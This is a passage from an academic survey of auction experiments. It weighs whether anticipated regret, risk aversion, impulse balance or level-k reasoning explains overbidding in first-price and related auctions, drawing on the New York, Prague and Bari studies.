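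Filiz and Ozbay's theory predicted that winner feedback would push the slope of bids below 0.75, but it did not. They respond by setting winner regret to zero, which makes their theory and the standard one predict the same bids in that condition. This is a fair reading of the data, but it means they kept only the successful one of the theory's two predictions about feedback. The data rule out a strong effect, since β = 1 would have lowered the slope to 0.60. A moderate effect could have gone undetected, because the confidence interval for the difference between winner feedback and no feedback runs from −0.10 to 0.06.

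Most experiments with repeated auctions also cast doubt on this effect, because feedback made no difference to bids in the first round, when subjects knew what they would learn but had not yet learned it.

### The Prague experiments

Katuščák and colleagues recruited 624 students in Prague and began with an auction in which one person bids against a computer whose bid is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. A bid of 40 wins 40% of the time, and a bidder with value v who bids b earns (v − b) × b/100 on average. This is highest when b is half of v. If feedback changes how much people care about regret, the effect should show up here, where bidders don't have to guess what other people will do.

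In two further protocols, two or four people bid against each other. In all three protocols, subjects worked at computers. They saw six values one at a time, one from each sixth of the range, and bid on each. They also answered quiz questions about the rules and made a practice bid. They could not bid more than the value they saw.

These precautions might have weakened the effect. The quiz mentioned feedback in every condition, so it could have made people think about the winning bid even if they would never learn it. The longer instructions could also have drawn attention away from feedback. Katuščák and colleagues therefore also replicated the New York procedure, using pencil and paper, ten values on one sheet, and the original instructions alongside a Czech translation, with no quiz and no limit on bids.

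Each session had equal numbers of men and women, and the same lists of values appeared in every feedback condition. The researchers could therefore compare people of the same sex who had faced the same values, which reduces noise. Stakes were also higher, with one unit of experimental money worth about $1.30 in the four-bidder auctions, compared with $0.50 in New York.

The table shows the average slopes. The confidence intervals follow from the standard errors Katuščák and colleagues report, and the last column gives the chance that each experiment would have detected a true difference as large as New York's.

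| Experiment | Subjects in the two conditions | No feedback | Loser feedback | Difference (95% interval) | Power to detect 0.093 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, four bidders | 64 | 0.790 | 0.883 | 0.093 (0.03 to 0.15) | 0.85 |
| Prague, one person against a computer | 144 | 0.706 | 0.691 | −0.015 (−0.05 to 0.02) | above 0.99 |
| Prague, two bidders | 144 | 0.688 | 0.678 | −0.010 (−0.05 to 0.03) | above 0.99 |
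| Prague, four bidders | 96 | 0.756 | 0.785 | 0.029 (−0.02 to 0.08) | 0.95 |
| Prague, New York procedure | 96 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.005 (−0.06 to 0.07) | 0.80 |

Loser feedback had no significant effect in any of the four protocols. Winner feedback, which Katuščák and colleagues tested only with the computer and with two bidders, changed the slope by 0.005 and 0.002.

Loser feedback did not significantly change the seller's revenue either, according to Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček's *Does Anticipated Regret Really Matter?* (2013), the working paper behind the article. Averaged over every possible grouping of subjects and values, revenue rose with loser feedback from 63.2 to 64.6 in their own four-bidder auction and fell from 68.1 to 66.7 in the replication. Individual slopes varied less with loser feedback than with winner feedback when people bid against the computer, but this pattern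 did not recur reliably elsewhere.

The Prague students differed from the New York ones. About 70% studied economics or business, and half already had a degree. Katuščák and colleagues analyzed undergraduates separately from more advanced students, and economics or business students separately from the rest, and found no consistent effect of feedback in any group. The differences that did appear were the opposite of what the regret theory predicts. Students of other subjects, for example, bid less with loser feedback when they bid against the computer. The 333 people who had bid in auctions outside the laboratory did not respond to feedback either, though this is a weak test because many of those auctions probably had different rules.

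Other one-shot experiments had similar results. In *Does regret matter in first-price auctions?*, Ratan and Wen (2016) also had people bid against programmed computers, and revealing the winning bid did not significantly change their bids. Ratan (2013) found the same when one person faced three computers that followed the equilibrium rule. People may mind losing to a computer less than losing to a person, but that objection does not apply to the Prague auctions, where people bid against each other.

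### How large an effect could remain?

The New York and Prague results conflict less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. The average of the two four-bidder differences from Prague, with more weight on the more precise one, is 0.02, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.06. This interval excludes the New York estimate but includes an effect half that size. If the true effect were that small, an experiment like the one in New York would find a significant difference about a third of the time, and only when chance had exaggerated the effect. This could plausibly explain the New York result.

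The auctions with one rival are stronger evidence against the original theory, because loser regret should matter more when competition is weaker. Under the linear formula, the New York slopes imply that feedback raised 1 + α from 1.25 to 2.23. The same proportional increase would have raised bids against the computer from 0.71 to 0.81 of value. Bids with feedback were actually 0.69 of value, and the upper end of the interval was 0.73.

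Battigalli and colleagues' theory predicts a smaller effect. In the earlier example with three rivals, learning the winning bid raised the best bid only from 0.79 to 0.82 of value, and the four-bidder results from Prague cannot rule out a rise that small. For the computer auction, the theory gives a best bid of (2 + 3θ)v/(4 + 5θ) if bidders learn only whether they won, and (1 + 2θ)v/(2 + 3θ) if losers learn the winning bid. With θ = 1, these are 0.56 and 0.60 of value. The data from the computer auction rule out even this rise of 0.04.

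### Why feedback might make no difference

People may not think about regret when they bid. After the four-bidder auction in Prague, losers reported some regret, rating it 3.50 on average. They had also predicted regret when asked about it after bidding but before hearing the result. But in Prague, unlike in New York, the people who reported more regret did not bid a larger share of their value. Katuščák and colleagues take this as a sign that bidders do not anticipate regret when it could still affect their bid. Self-reports are weak evidence for this conclusion because people may use the rating scale differently, and an April 2013 draft of the working paper called the same kind of evidence inconclusive.

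Another possibility is that people anticipate regret, but feedback doesn't change how much regret they anticipate on average. Prague subjects who were to learn the winning bid expected a regret of 5.49 if they lost to a slightly higher bid and 3.95 if they lost to a much higher one. Subjects who would not learn it gave a single rating of 4.53. Knowing the winning bid makes a narrow loss worse and a wide loss easier to bear, and these effects may cancel out on average. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok's model implies this if the regret weights are fixed.

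The Prague replication also fits this reading. Subjects there rated their expected regret at losing 4.02 without feedback and 4.08 with it, whereas loser feedback in New York had raised that rating by 2.30 points. Feedback also raised bids in New York but not in Prague. The conflicting results may therefore be better evidence on whether feedback produces regret than on whether regret raises bids.

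In *Reservation values and regret in laboratory first price auctions*, Turocy and Watson (2012) gave losing bidders the option of buying at a fixed price, so that losing no longer meant earning nothing. For any given beliefs about rivals, the bid that maximised expected money stayed the same. People bid less aggressively when they had this option. This fits the idea that bidders dread coming away with nothing, regardless of what they will learn about the other bids, although someone who enjoys winning might react in the same way.

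Regret that doesn't depend on feedback could explain why subjects in Prague overbid so much even when they got no feedback. Against the computer, they bid 0.71 of their value, although bidding half would have earned them the most. Mistaken beliefs about other people cannot explain this, because nobody else was bidding. But a single strength of regret, α, does not fit all the auctions. Without feedback, the slopes imply an α of 1.4 against the computer and 1.2 against one other person, but only 0.03 against three others in the computerised auction and 0.4 in the replication. Risk aversion has the same problem, because its formula is identical.

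Finally, feedback may affect some people in some settings, but too unreliably for a seller to count on it. In the April 2013 draft, Katuščák and colleagues wrote that any effect in one-shot auctions seemed to depend on the place and the bidders. This is hard to refute because someone can always point to an untested difference between New York and Prague, but none of the differences they could test explained the results.

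People may need to experience regret before they take it into account. Feedback seems to affect bids when the same people bid repeatedly, although Long and Tong (2023), in *Replication Report for "Regret and Feedback Information in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions"*, reran one such experiment and found smaller differences than the original study did.

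## Does regret explain bids in repeated auctions, and can it be told apart from risk aversion?

In repeated auctions, bids can reflect both the regret bidders expect and the regret they felt in earlier rounds. Only first-round bids, like bids in a single auction, can reflect expected regret without regret from earlier rounds.

### Effects that appear after the first round

In 1985, Isaac and Walker ran a comparison in repeated auctions between groups that learned only the winning bid after each round and groups that learned all the bids. Filiz and Ozbay report that bids were higher in the groups that saw only the winning bid. Winner regret predicts this difference, because losers could see what they had missed in both conditions, but winners could see how much they had overpaid only when the losing bids were public. Ockenfels and Selten (2004), in *Impulse Balance Equilibrium and Feedback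 in First Price Auctions*, made the same comparison and found that revealing the losing bids lowered the seller's revenue and reduced bids in every round except the first.

Filiz and Ozbay argue that their theory can also account for the first round. Everyone knew that they would learn the winning bid if they lost, so anticipated loser regret was the same in both conditions. Only anticipated winner regret could differ, and their New York subjects did not act on it. The later rounds then need another explanation, since the losing bids did matter once people had seen some.

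In Neugebauer and Selten's *Individual Behavior of First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2002), 174 students in Bari each bid in 100 auctions against two to eight computers. The item was always worth 100 to the student, and each computer's bid was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The students knew this, so they could learn nothing new about their rivals' strategy from feedback. Both risk-neutral and risk-averse bidders should therefore make the same bid in all 100 auctions.

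In the first auction, 130 of the 174 students bid below the risk-neutral bid, and feedback made no significant difference. The averages over all 100 auctions look different.

| Bidders, including the student | Risk-neutral bid | Told only whether they won | Losers see the winning bid | Highest rival bid always shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7 | 70.2 | 73.7 | 69.6 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 73.7 |
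| 5 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 85.8 | 74.3 |
| 6 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 88.2 | 85.0 |
| 9 | 88.9 | 81.2 | 89.7 | 86.3 |

On average, 75% of students overbid when losers saw the winning bid, compared with 41% when students learned only whether they had won and 48% when they always saw the highest rival bid.

The effect of group size is hard to reconcile with the linear regret formula, in which loser regret matters less when there are more bidders. Showing losers the winning bid raised bids by 3.5 with three bidders and by 8.5 with nine, and the differences between conditions were significant only with five or more bidders.

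Neugebauer and Perote, in a working paper subtitled *The Importance of Information Feedback in Experimental Markets*, found a similar effect among people bidding against each other. They had 28 first-year students in York bid in markets of seven for 100 rounds. For the first 50 rounds the students got no feedback, and their bids averaged 3.0% below the equilibrium of 6/7 of value. For the next 50 they saw the winning bid, and the share of students whose average bid was above equilibrium rose from 32% to 71%. In round 51, before anyone had seen a winning bid, bids were still 0.7% below equilibrium. Overbidding predominated from round 52 on. Feedback always came second, so practice could have contributed, but students had not systematically overbid in the 28 rounds before the change.

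### Bidding by impulse

Ockenfels and Selten explain these adjustments without assuming that bidders maximise anything. Their explanation builds on learning direction theory, which Neugebauer and Selten illustrate with an archer who misses to the right and therefore aims further left. A bidder who paid more than necessary tends to bid less next time, and one who lost at a price they could have afforded tends to bid more.

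Selten, Abbink and Cox made this idea quantitative in 2001, in *Learning Direction Theory and the Winner's Curse*. Applied to a first-price auction, their impulse balance theory works as follows. If the highest rival bid is z, a bidder who wins with b receives a downward impulse of b − z. A bidder with value v who loses to an affordable bid receives an upward impulse of v − z. In the long run, bids settle where

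average upward impulse = λ × average downward impulse.

The impulses equal winner regret and loser regret in the linear formula. In that formula the bidder weighs regret against profit, but in this model the bid depends only on the balance of the two impulses. If people react less to overpaying than to missing a bargain, the weight λ is below 1 and they overbid.

If λ is 1 and a student in Bari faces two computers and always sees the highest rival bid, a bid of 75 produces an average downward impulse of 14.1 and an average upward impulse of 5.2, so the student will tend to bid less. A bid of 55 produces a downward impulse of 5.5 and an upward impulse of 14.2, so the student will tend to bid more. The two impulses are equal, at 9.3, when the bid is 65.3, slightly below the risk-neutral bid of 66.7.

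If only losers see the highest rival bid, winners can't tell how much they overpaid. Neugebauer and Selten suggest that bidders then count their impulses to raise or lower the bid, ignoring the size of each one. If both kinds of impulse carry equal weight, the bid settles where the student wins half the time, which is 70.7 against two computers. So hiding the highest rival bid from winners turns slight underbidding into overbidding.

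The theory predicts nothing about the first bid, because no impulse has occurred yet. It can therefore fit the later rounds of these experiments, in which feedback mattered, without implying any effect in the first round.

The bids also moved in the predicted directions. Students changed their bid 87% of the time, even though their value and their rivals' strategy stayed the same. Those who saw the winning bid only after losing raised their bid after 65% of losses and lowered it after 59% of wins. Some of this would happen by chance, since someone who bids at random is more likely to win with a high bid and will usually bid less the next time. To check for this, Neugebauer and Selten shuffled the order of the computers' bids 1,000 times for each student and counted how often the student's bids would have moved in the predicted direction. The actual number was higher for 160 of the 174 students.

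The theory does less well at predicting the size of bids. Students who learned only whether they had won could also only count impulses, so they should have bid as much as those who saw the winning bid after a loss, but they bid less. To fit their bids, Neugebauer and Selten had to set λ at 1.74, compared with 1.01 in the other group, and they admit having no intuition for such a large weight. Even then, the theory predicts that the gap between the two groups shrinks as the number of bidders grows, but it widened. The theory's predictions came closest to the average bids of 54% of students, compared with 32% for risk aversion and 14% for the risk-neutral equilibrium. But this comparison favours impulse balance, which had a separately fitted weight in two of the three conditions, while the risk-aversion model had one parameter for everybody.

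*A non-game-theoretic approach to bidding in first-price and all-pay auctions* (Pezanis-Christou and Wu, 2018) proposes a version in which bidders anticipate their impulses. It measures the impulses by the distance between a bidder's own bid and the highest rival value, so the bidder needs no theory of how rivals bid. If λ is 1, the bid is exactly the risk-neutral equilibrium bid. If λ is 0.5, a bidder with value 80 and three rivals bids about 64 instead of 60. This version also applies to the first round, so it no longer explains, as the original theory did, why feedback has no effect in that round.

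### Repeated bidding against computers

*Regret and Feedback Information in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, which Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok published in 2008, tested both kinds of regret over 100 decisions. The four feedback conditions, each with twenty Penn State students, varied whether losers saw the winning bid and whether winners saw the second-highest bid. Each student bid against two computers, which drew values from 1 to 100 and bid two thirds of them. Students kept the same value for 20 decisions before getting a new one, and each bid applied to ten separate auctions at once.

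In the original experiment, students bid 0.766 of their value when losers saw the winning bid, and 0.726 when winners also saw the second-highest bid. Long and Tong repeated these two conditions at Wisconsin and Cornell, both online and in person, with 32 to 36 people in each condition. Seeing the second-highest bid lowered bids in all four replications, by 0.015, 0.023, 0.018 and 0.033 of value, but only the last difference was significant. Pooling the four, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a difference of 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.039. Winner regret therefore seems to affect repeated bids, by about half as much as the original experiment suggested. Long and Tong did not repeat the conditions that isolate loser regret, which is the kind that could explain overbidding.

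Repetition seems to matter here, since feedback made no significant difference to bids in Ratan and Wen's one-shot auctions against computers. Risk aversion, unlike anticipated loser regret, predicts this result. But if people act on regret only after they have felt it, a single auction could not have shown its effect.

### Why risk aversion predicts the same bids

Feedback effects count against risk aversion as a complete explanation, because a risk-averse bidder who knows the odds has no reason to care what they will learn after the auction. But neither these effects nor the level of bids shows why people overbid in the first place.

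With G(b) again the probability that a bid of b wins, a risk-averse bidder who maximises (v − b)^r × G(b) chooses b so that

(v − b)G′(b)/G(b) = r.

For a bidder with linear loser regret and no winner regret, the condition derived earlier becomes

(v − b)G′(b)/G(b) = 1/(1 + α).

The two conditions are the same when r = 1/(1+α). The α of 1.23 estimated from the New York experiment corresponds to an r of 0.45. Economists usually measure relative risk aversion as 1 − r, which here is 0.55.

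The match holds without uniform values or equilibrium, because G can be any belief about the rivals. So adding bidders or changing the distribution of values cannot distinguish linear loser regret from this form of risk aversion in a first-price auction. Pezanis-Christou and Wu show that, with uniform values, the equivalence also extends to bidders who misjudge probabilities and to bidders who weigh anticipated impulses unequally. With two bidders, for example, an impulse weight of λ gives the same bids as r = √λ.

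Risk-averse bidders and bidders with only loser regret should both bid at or above the risk-neutral equilibrium, so bids below it contradict both explanations. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013), in *Varying the number of bidders in the first-price sealed-bid auction*, gave bidders no feedback and found that average bids were above equilibrium in small groups and below it in large ones. The Bari students who learned only whether they had won showed the same pattern.

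### Removing the risk

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok (2009), in *A Direct Test of Risk Aversion and Regret in First Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, tried to separate regret from risk aversion by changing how much risk a bid carried. They paid some subjects the result of one auction per bid and others the average result of ten. Averaging removes most of the risk, so risk-averse subjects should bid less. Expected profit and expected regret stay the same, so subjects with linear regret should bid the same under both payment schemes.

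Suppose a bidder with value 80 and r = 0.5 faces the two computers that bid two thirds of their values. A bid of 64 wins 92% of the time and earns 16 when it wins, while the risk-neutral bid of 53.3 wins 64% of the time and earns 26.7 when it wins. If one auction counts, the expected utilities are 3.69 and 3.30, so the bidder prefers 64. If the average of ten auctions counts, they are 3.84 and 4.10, so the bidder prefers 53.3.

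The experiment tested three payment schemes with each of the four kinds of feedback. Subjects paid for ten auctions also saw ten results, so to separate the two effects, one group was paid for a single auction but saw nine more results that did not count. Each of the 12 combinations had 20 subjects, who made 100 decisions each. The table shows average bids as a share of value. The last row gives the bids that risk aversion implies for people paid the average of ten auctions, based on the bids in the second row. The most profitable bid was 0.667 of value throughout.

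| Payment and results shown | No feedback on bids | Losers see the winning bid | Winners see the second-highest bid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for one, shown one | 0.764 | 0.760 | 0.738 | 0.704 |
| Paid for one, shown ten | 0.727 | 0.758 | 0.675 | 0.718 |
| Paid the average of ten, shown ten | 0.715 | 0.766 | 0.697 | 0.726 |
| Risk-aversion prediction for the average of ten | 0.702 | 0.723 | 0.672 | 0.699 |

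Paying for the average of ten did not significantly lower bids under any kind of feedback. With only 20 people in each cell, a single comparison could easily have missed the predicted drop. Across all four comparisons, however, bids rose by an average of 0.007, with a standard error of about 0.009, whereas risk aversion implied an average drop of 0.021.

This is good evidence against people being risk-averse about each auction separately, but weaker evidence against risk aversion over total earnings. Every auction counted towards a subject's pay, and those paid for one auction per bid made about 11 cents per decision. Over 100 decisions most of the risk averages out, so someone who thought about the whole session had little reason to overbid in either condition. In at least one other experiment, however, reducing the risk of bidding did reduce overbidding at high values.

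The regret predictions did better. Nine of the 12 comparisons between feedback conditions were significant in the predicted direction. The main failure was that showing losers the winning bid did not raise bids when subjects saw only one result per bid. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok suggest that subjects who would not see the winning bid if they lost were bidding high to win and learn something about the computers. That is possible but a little strained, because subjects could type in any bid and see its chance of winning and expected profit before confirming it.

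Subjects could have found the most profitable bid by trying a few numbers on that screen, yet those paid for one auction per bid overbid and earned about a fifth less than they could have. Mistaken beliefs about rivals are an unlikely cause, because the computer displayed the odds.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok call their evidence for regret "overwhelming". It is strong evidence that feedback affects bids, but feedback accounts for only part of the overbidding. Among subjects paid the average of ten, those who saw the winning bid after losing bid 0.099 above the most profitable share of value, while those with no feedback still bid 0.049 above it. The 2009 article also appears to share data with the 2008 one, so the two may not be independent evidence. The averages and spreads that Long and Tong list for two of the 2008 conditions match the 2009 figures for the average of ten almost exactly.

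Both effects were present at the end of the 100 decisions. When subjects were paid for the average of ten, fitted trend lines suggest that showing losers the winning bid raised bids by 0.064 of value at the start and 0.037 at the end. Showing winners the second-highest bid raised bids by 0.020 at the start, the opposite of what regret predicts, but lowered them by 0.057 at the end. This looks as though people anticipated loser regret but had to feel winner regret before they acted on it. However, the starting values come from lines fitted to all 100 decisions, so they mostly reflect bids made after feedback.

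### Third-price auctions

In a third-price auction, risk aversion lowers bids and loser regret raises them. With uniform values, the risk-neutral equilibrium bid is (N−1)v/(N−2), so a bidder with value 80 in a group of five bids 106.7. Raising this bid slightly matters only if the highest rival bid is about the same. The bidder then wins and pays the third-highest bid, which can be anything up to 106.7 but averages 80, so the extra win is a fair gamble. A risk-averse bidder avoids this gamble by bidding less, while a bidder with loser regret bids more to avoid missing a bargain.

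Kagel and Levin's subjects mostly underbid in groups of five, as risk aversion predicts, but mostly overbid in groups of ten. Filiz and Ozbay treat the overbidding as evidence against risk aversion, and later wrote an article on loser regret in this format.

Winners' regret at paying more than the object is worth does not easily explain the switch either. At the equilibrium bid the extra win is a fair gamble, so the expected loss from overpaying equals the expected gain from a bargain, whatever the size of the group. If both regrets are proportional, the stronger one pushes bids in the same direction in groups of five and ten. A switch requires something that grows faster than the amounts at stake, and risk aversion is one candidate. For a bidder with value 80, the price of that extra win has a standard deviation of about 21 in groups of five and 9 in groups of ten, so dislike of risk could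 outweigh loser regret in the smaller group and not in the larger one. Explaining bids in this format may therefore require both regret and risk aversion, although the format was expected to separate them.

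## How does a level-k bidder choose a bid?

Level-k bidders care only about money, but they misjudge their rivals. Each assumes that everyone else reasons one step less than they do, then chooses the best bid against such rivals.

### From guessing games to levels

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The reader whose picks come closest to the average choice wins, so the best entry depends on what the other readers will pick, and they are also trying to predict everyone else's picks.

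In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had people in groups of 15 to 18 each pick a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to p times the average won 20 marks, about $13. Suppose p is 2/3. Someone who thinks the others pick at random expects an average of 50 and should pick about 33. Someone who expects the others to pick 33 should pick 22, and one more step of this reasoning leads to about 15. After n steps, the pick is 50pⁿ. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

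Nobody picked 0 in the first round when p was 1/2 or 2/3. The average pick was 27 when p was 1/2, 37 when it was 2/3 and 60 when it was 4/3. In the groups with p below 1, almost half the picks were close to the first or second step, and at most a tenth were at the third step or beyond. Picks fell in later rounds, but not because people reasoned further. Nagel explained the fall with learning direction theory, which Neugebauer and Selten later applied to repeated bidding. Level-k models therefore describe how people play a game before they have had a chance to learn it.

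Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players' Models of Other Players*, studied two-player games in which each player chooses among three options. They described five types of player, who differ in their beliefs about other players and in how well they find the best option given those beliefs. The subjects played a series of different games without learning the results, so each person's choices provided several clues to their type.

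The number of subjects assigned to each level depended on which types Stahl and Wilson allowed. According to a survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Stahl and Wilson's 1994 analysis confidently classified 35 of 40 subjects: 8 at level 1, 18 at level 2, and 9 who played the equilibrium with some errors. Their 1995 analysis of a similar experiment added a "worldly" type who responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. It classified 17 subjects as worldly and only one as level 2. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri suspect that the worldly type, which has several adjustable parameters, fits the data too easily.

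Nagel's results have another explanation. When p is 2/3, no number above 67 is a sensible pick, because two thirds of the average can never be higher. A player might rule out those numbers, assume that the others pick at random from what is left, and choose 22, which is also the level-2 pick. Costa-Gomes and Crawford later separated the two ways of reasoning with 16 two-person guessing games. Of 88 subjects, 43 made exactly the guesses of a single type in at least seven games. Twenty were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, while 8 played the equilibrium. None of the 43 followed the rule of eliminating numbers first.

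### Levels and hierarchies

A level-k model starts from a level-0 player, or L0, who doesn't think about the other players. An L1 player chooses the best response to L0, an L2 player the best response to L1, and so on. Players at L1 and above understand the rules and respond correctly to what they believe. Estimates usually put few or no people at L0. It mainly describes how L1 players expect others to behave, and what L2 players think L1 players expect. Crawford and colleagues think people stop after a few steps mostly because they expect others to stop, not because they can't go on, but call the evidence inconclusive.

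Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a variant in which players respond to a mixture of all the levels below their own. The share of people who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. Players know the relative shares of the lower levels but overlook everyone at their own level or above. Values of τ between 1 and 2 fit nearly 100 games, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 for new ones.

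With τ = 1.5, a player who takes two steps believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the guessing game with p = 2/3, this player expects an average of 40 and picks 26.7, while an L2 player picks 22.2. The two models predict the same choice at level 1, since the only lower level is L0.

An auction is harder to model than a guessing game because bidders have private information. L1 bidders must assume something about how L0's bid depends on a value or signal that they cannot see. Gneezy (2005), in *Step-level reasoning and bidding in auctions*, avoided the problem by testing a step-level model in simplified common-value auctions without private information. Crawford and Iriberri considered two answers:

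- **Random L0** bids any amount between the lowest and highest possible value with equal chance, regardless of its own information.
- **Truthful L0** bids what its own information suggests the object is worth.

Each L0 has its own L1 and L2. A "random L1" bidder believes that the others bid at random, but does not bid that way. Likewise, a "truthful L1" bidder believes that the others bid what they think the object is worth. Crawford and Iriberri stop at L2 because higher levels seem to be rare.

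### Private values: where the levels agree with equilibrium

In second-price auctions with private values, bidding one's value is the dominant strategy, so every bidder from L1 up does it, whatever they believe about rivals. Level-k reasoning, like regret, therefore cannot explain overbidding in these auctions.

In a first-price auction the bidder maximises (v − b)G(b), where G(b) is the believed probability that a bid of b wins. At the best bid,

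v − b = G(b)/G′(b).

Suppose there are N bidders with values spread uniformly between 0 and V. A random L1 bidder thinks that each rival's bid is equally likely to be anything in that range, so G(b) = (b/V)^(N−1). The ratio G(b)/G′(b) is then b/(N−1), and solving for b gives

b = (N−1)v/N.

A random L1 bidder bids the risk-neutral equilibrium amount. A random L2 bidder expects rivals to follow this rule, so their bids are spread uniformly between 0 and (N−1)V/N. This multiplies G(b) by a constant, which cancels in the ratio, so the best bid stays the same. The same argument applies to L3 and every higher level.

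If rivals bid their values and the values are uniform, the bids are uniform too, so truthful L1 faces the same G(b) as random L1 and chooses the same bid. A bidder in the cognitive hierarchy expects a mixture of these uniform distributions, and the constant cancels again.

With four bidders and a value of 80, all these bidders bid 60, but random L1 expects that bid to win with probability 0.216, whereas in equilibrium it wins with probability 0.512. Bidding 64 instead of 60 therefore lowers expected profit by 0.13 under L1's beliefs and by 0.30 in equilibrium. If people make mistakes more often when they expect to lose less from them, L1's bids should be more scattered than equilibrium bids, but over most of the range this gives L1 bidders no reason to err upwards.

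Most private-value experiments, including those in New York and Prague, use uniform values, so wrong beliefs of this kind cannot account for the overbidding in them. Crawford and Iriberri point out that level-k and equilibrium bids also coincide in Kagel and Levin's third-price auctions. In *Going... going... wrong*, Rasooly (2021) later tested the level-k model in two simple auctions where it clearly differs from equilibrium, an all-pay auction and a first-price auction in which bids may be cancelled.

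The auctions against computers give a different reason to doubt level-k models, which assume that people respond correctly to their beliefs, apart from random error. In Prague and Bari, subjects knew that they faced the kind of random rival that L1 imagines, yet they bid too much in Prague and mostly too little in their first auction in Bari.

### Private values: where they part

To separate L1 from equilibrium, the experimenter can make some values more common than others. Let two bidders have values between 0 and 1, and let the probability that a value is below v be

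F(v) = v^a.

When a = 1, the values are uniform. When a = 1/2, low values are more common, and half of all values are below 0.25. When a = 2, high values are more common, and half of all values are above 0.71.

For the equilibrium, suppose the rival bids a fraction c of their value. A bid of b wins if the rival's value is below b/c, so G(b) = (b/c)^a and G(b)/G′(b) = b/a. Solving v − b = b/a gives

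b = av/(a+1).

The fraction c has cancelled, so if both bidders follow this rule, neither gains by leaving it.

A random L1 bidder expects the rival's bid to be uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of values. A bid of b then wins with probability G(b) = b, so the best bid is v/2 for every a. An equilibrium bidder bids v/3 when a = 1/2 and 2v/3 when a = 2. L1 therefore bids more than the equilibrium bidder when a = 1/2 and less when a = 2.

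When low values are common, an equilibrium bidder bids low because the rival probably has a low value. L1 ignores this. With a value of 0.9 and a = 1/2, L1 bids 0.45. An equilibrium rival never bids more than 0.33, so L1 is certain to win and earns 0.45. The equilibrium bid of 0.30 would win 95% of the time and earn 0.57 on average. When high values are common, L1 underestimates the competition and bids too low.

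A random L2 bidder expects the rival to bid half of the rival's own value, so G(b) = (2b)^a for bids up to 1/2. The best bid is again av/(a+1), but capped at 1/2 because L1 never bids more than that. When a = 1/2, L2 always bids the equilibrium amount, but when a = 2, L2 bids less than that if v is above 3/4.

A truthful L1 bidder expects the rival to bid their full value, so G(b) = b^a and the L1 bidder bids av/(a+1). A truthful L2 bidder expects the rival to bid a/(a+1) of their value and chooses the same bid as L1. In this example, both truthful levels bid the equilibrium amount for every a.

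| Bidder with value 0.9 | a = 1/2 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Random L1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Random L2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Truthful L1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Truthful L2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 and a = 1/2, a bidder two steps above random L0 will bid 0.34, which is between the L2 and L1 bids.

In the table, only random L1 overbids, and only when low values are common. Level-k reasoning has no general tendency to raise bids in private-value auctions. This makes it easier to refute than loser regret, which raises bids for any distribution of values, but it also limits the model to explaining overbidding in experiments with the right distribution of values.

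Palfrey, Goeree and Holt ran a private-value experiment with nearly uniform values. Each of two bidders had a value of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 11 in one version and 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 12 in the other, all equally likely, and could bid only whole numbers. Crawford and Iriberri found that random L1 and L2 depart from the equilibrium bid only at a value of 12, where the equilibrium bid is 5. An L1 bidder thinks the rival is equally likely to bid any whole number from 0 to 12, with ties decided by chance, and so bids 6, which earns 3.00 on average, compared with 2.96 for a bid of 5. An L2 bidder with the same value knows that L1 never bids 5, and so bids 4.

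### Common values: why L1 suffers the winner's curse

In a common-value auction, a bidder who misjudges how rivals bid also misjudges what winning implies about the object's value. In Kagel and Levin's design, each signal is equally likely to fall anywhere within a/2 of the object's true value, where a is now the spread of the signals. This example again has six bidders and a = 24, but it uses a second-price auction and excludes signals near the ends of the range of possible values.

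A bid in a second-price auction determines whether the bidder wins but not what they pay. Raising it slightly changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is almost the same, so the bidder should bid what the object would be worth on average in that case. In equilibrium everyone uses the same rule, so bidders who tie have the same signal.

If the highest rival signal equals the bidder's own signal, x, the other four signals are lower, which suggests that x is near the top of the interval around the true value. On average, x lies 5/6 of the way up this interval, or 20 above the bottom, while the true value lies 12 above the bottom. The signal is therefore 8 too high on average, and the equilibrium bid is x − 8. With N bidders, the equilibrium bid is below the signal by a/2 − a/N.

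A random L1 bidder thinks that rivals bid without looking at their signals. It therefore learns nothing about the object's value from beating them, and bids its own signal, x, which is what it expects the object to be worth. If all six bidders do this, the one with the highest signal wins and pays the second-highest signal, which is 5.1 above the true value on average. In equilibrium, the winner would earn 2.9 on average. L1 bids a/2 − a/N more than an equilibrium bidder, where a is the spread of the signals and N is the number of bidders. This difference is zero with two bidders and grows with the number of bidders and the spread of the signals.

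Random L2 knows that L1 rivals bid their signals and that beating them is bad news. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Supplement to "Level-k Auctions"*, show that if the highest rival signal is d below x, the object is worth

x − a/2 + a/N − d/N

on average, which here is x − 8 − d/6. An L2 bidder who bids d below their signal ties with a rival whose signal is also d below x. The bid should equal the object's expected worth in that case, so d = 8 + d/6. This gives d = 9.6 and a bid of x − 9.6.

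L2 overcorrects by 1.6 because it believes its rivals bid too much. If rivals overbid and their bids are still no higher than a bidder's own, their signals must be lower than they would be in an equilibrium tie, so the object is probably worth less. Higher bids by rivals therefore tend to lower a bidder's best bid in a common-value auction.

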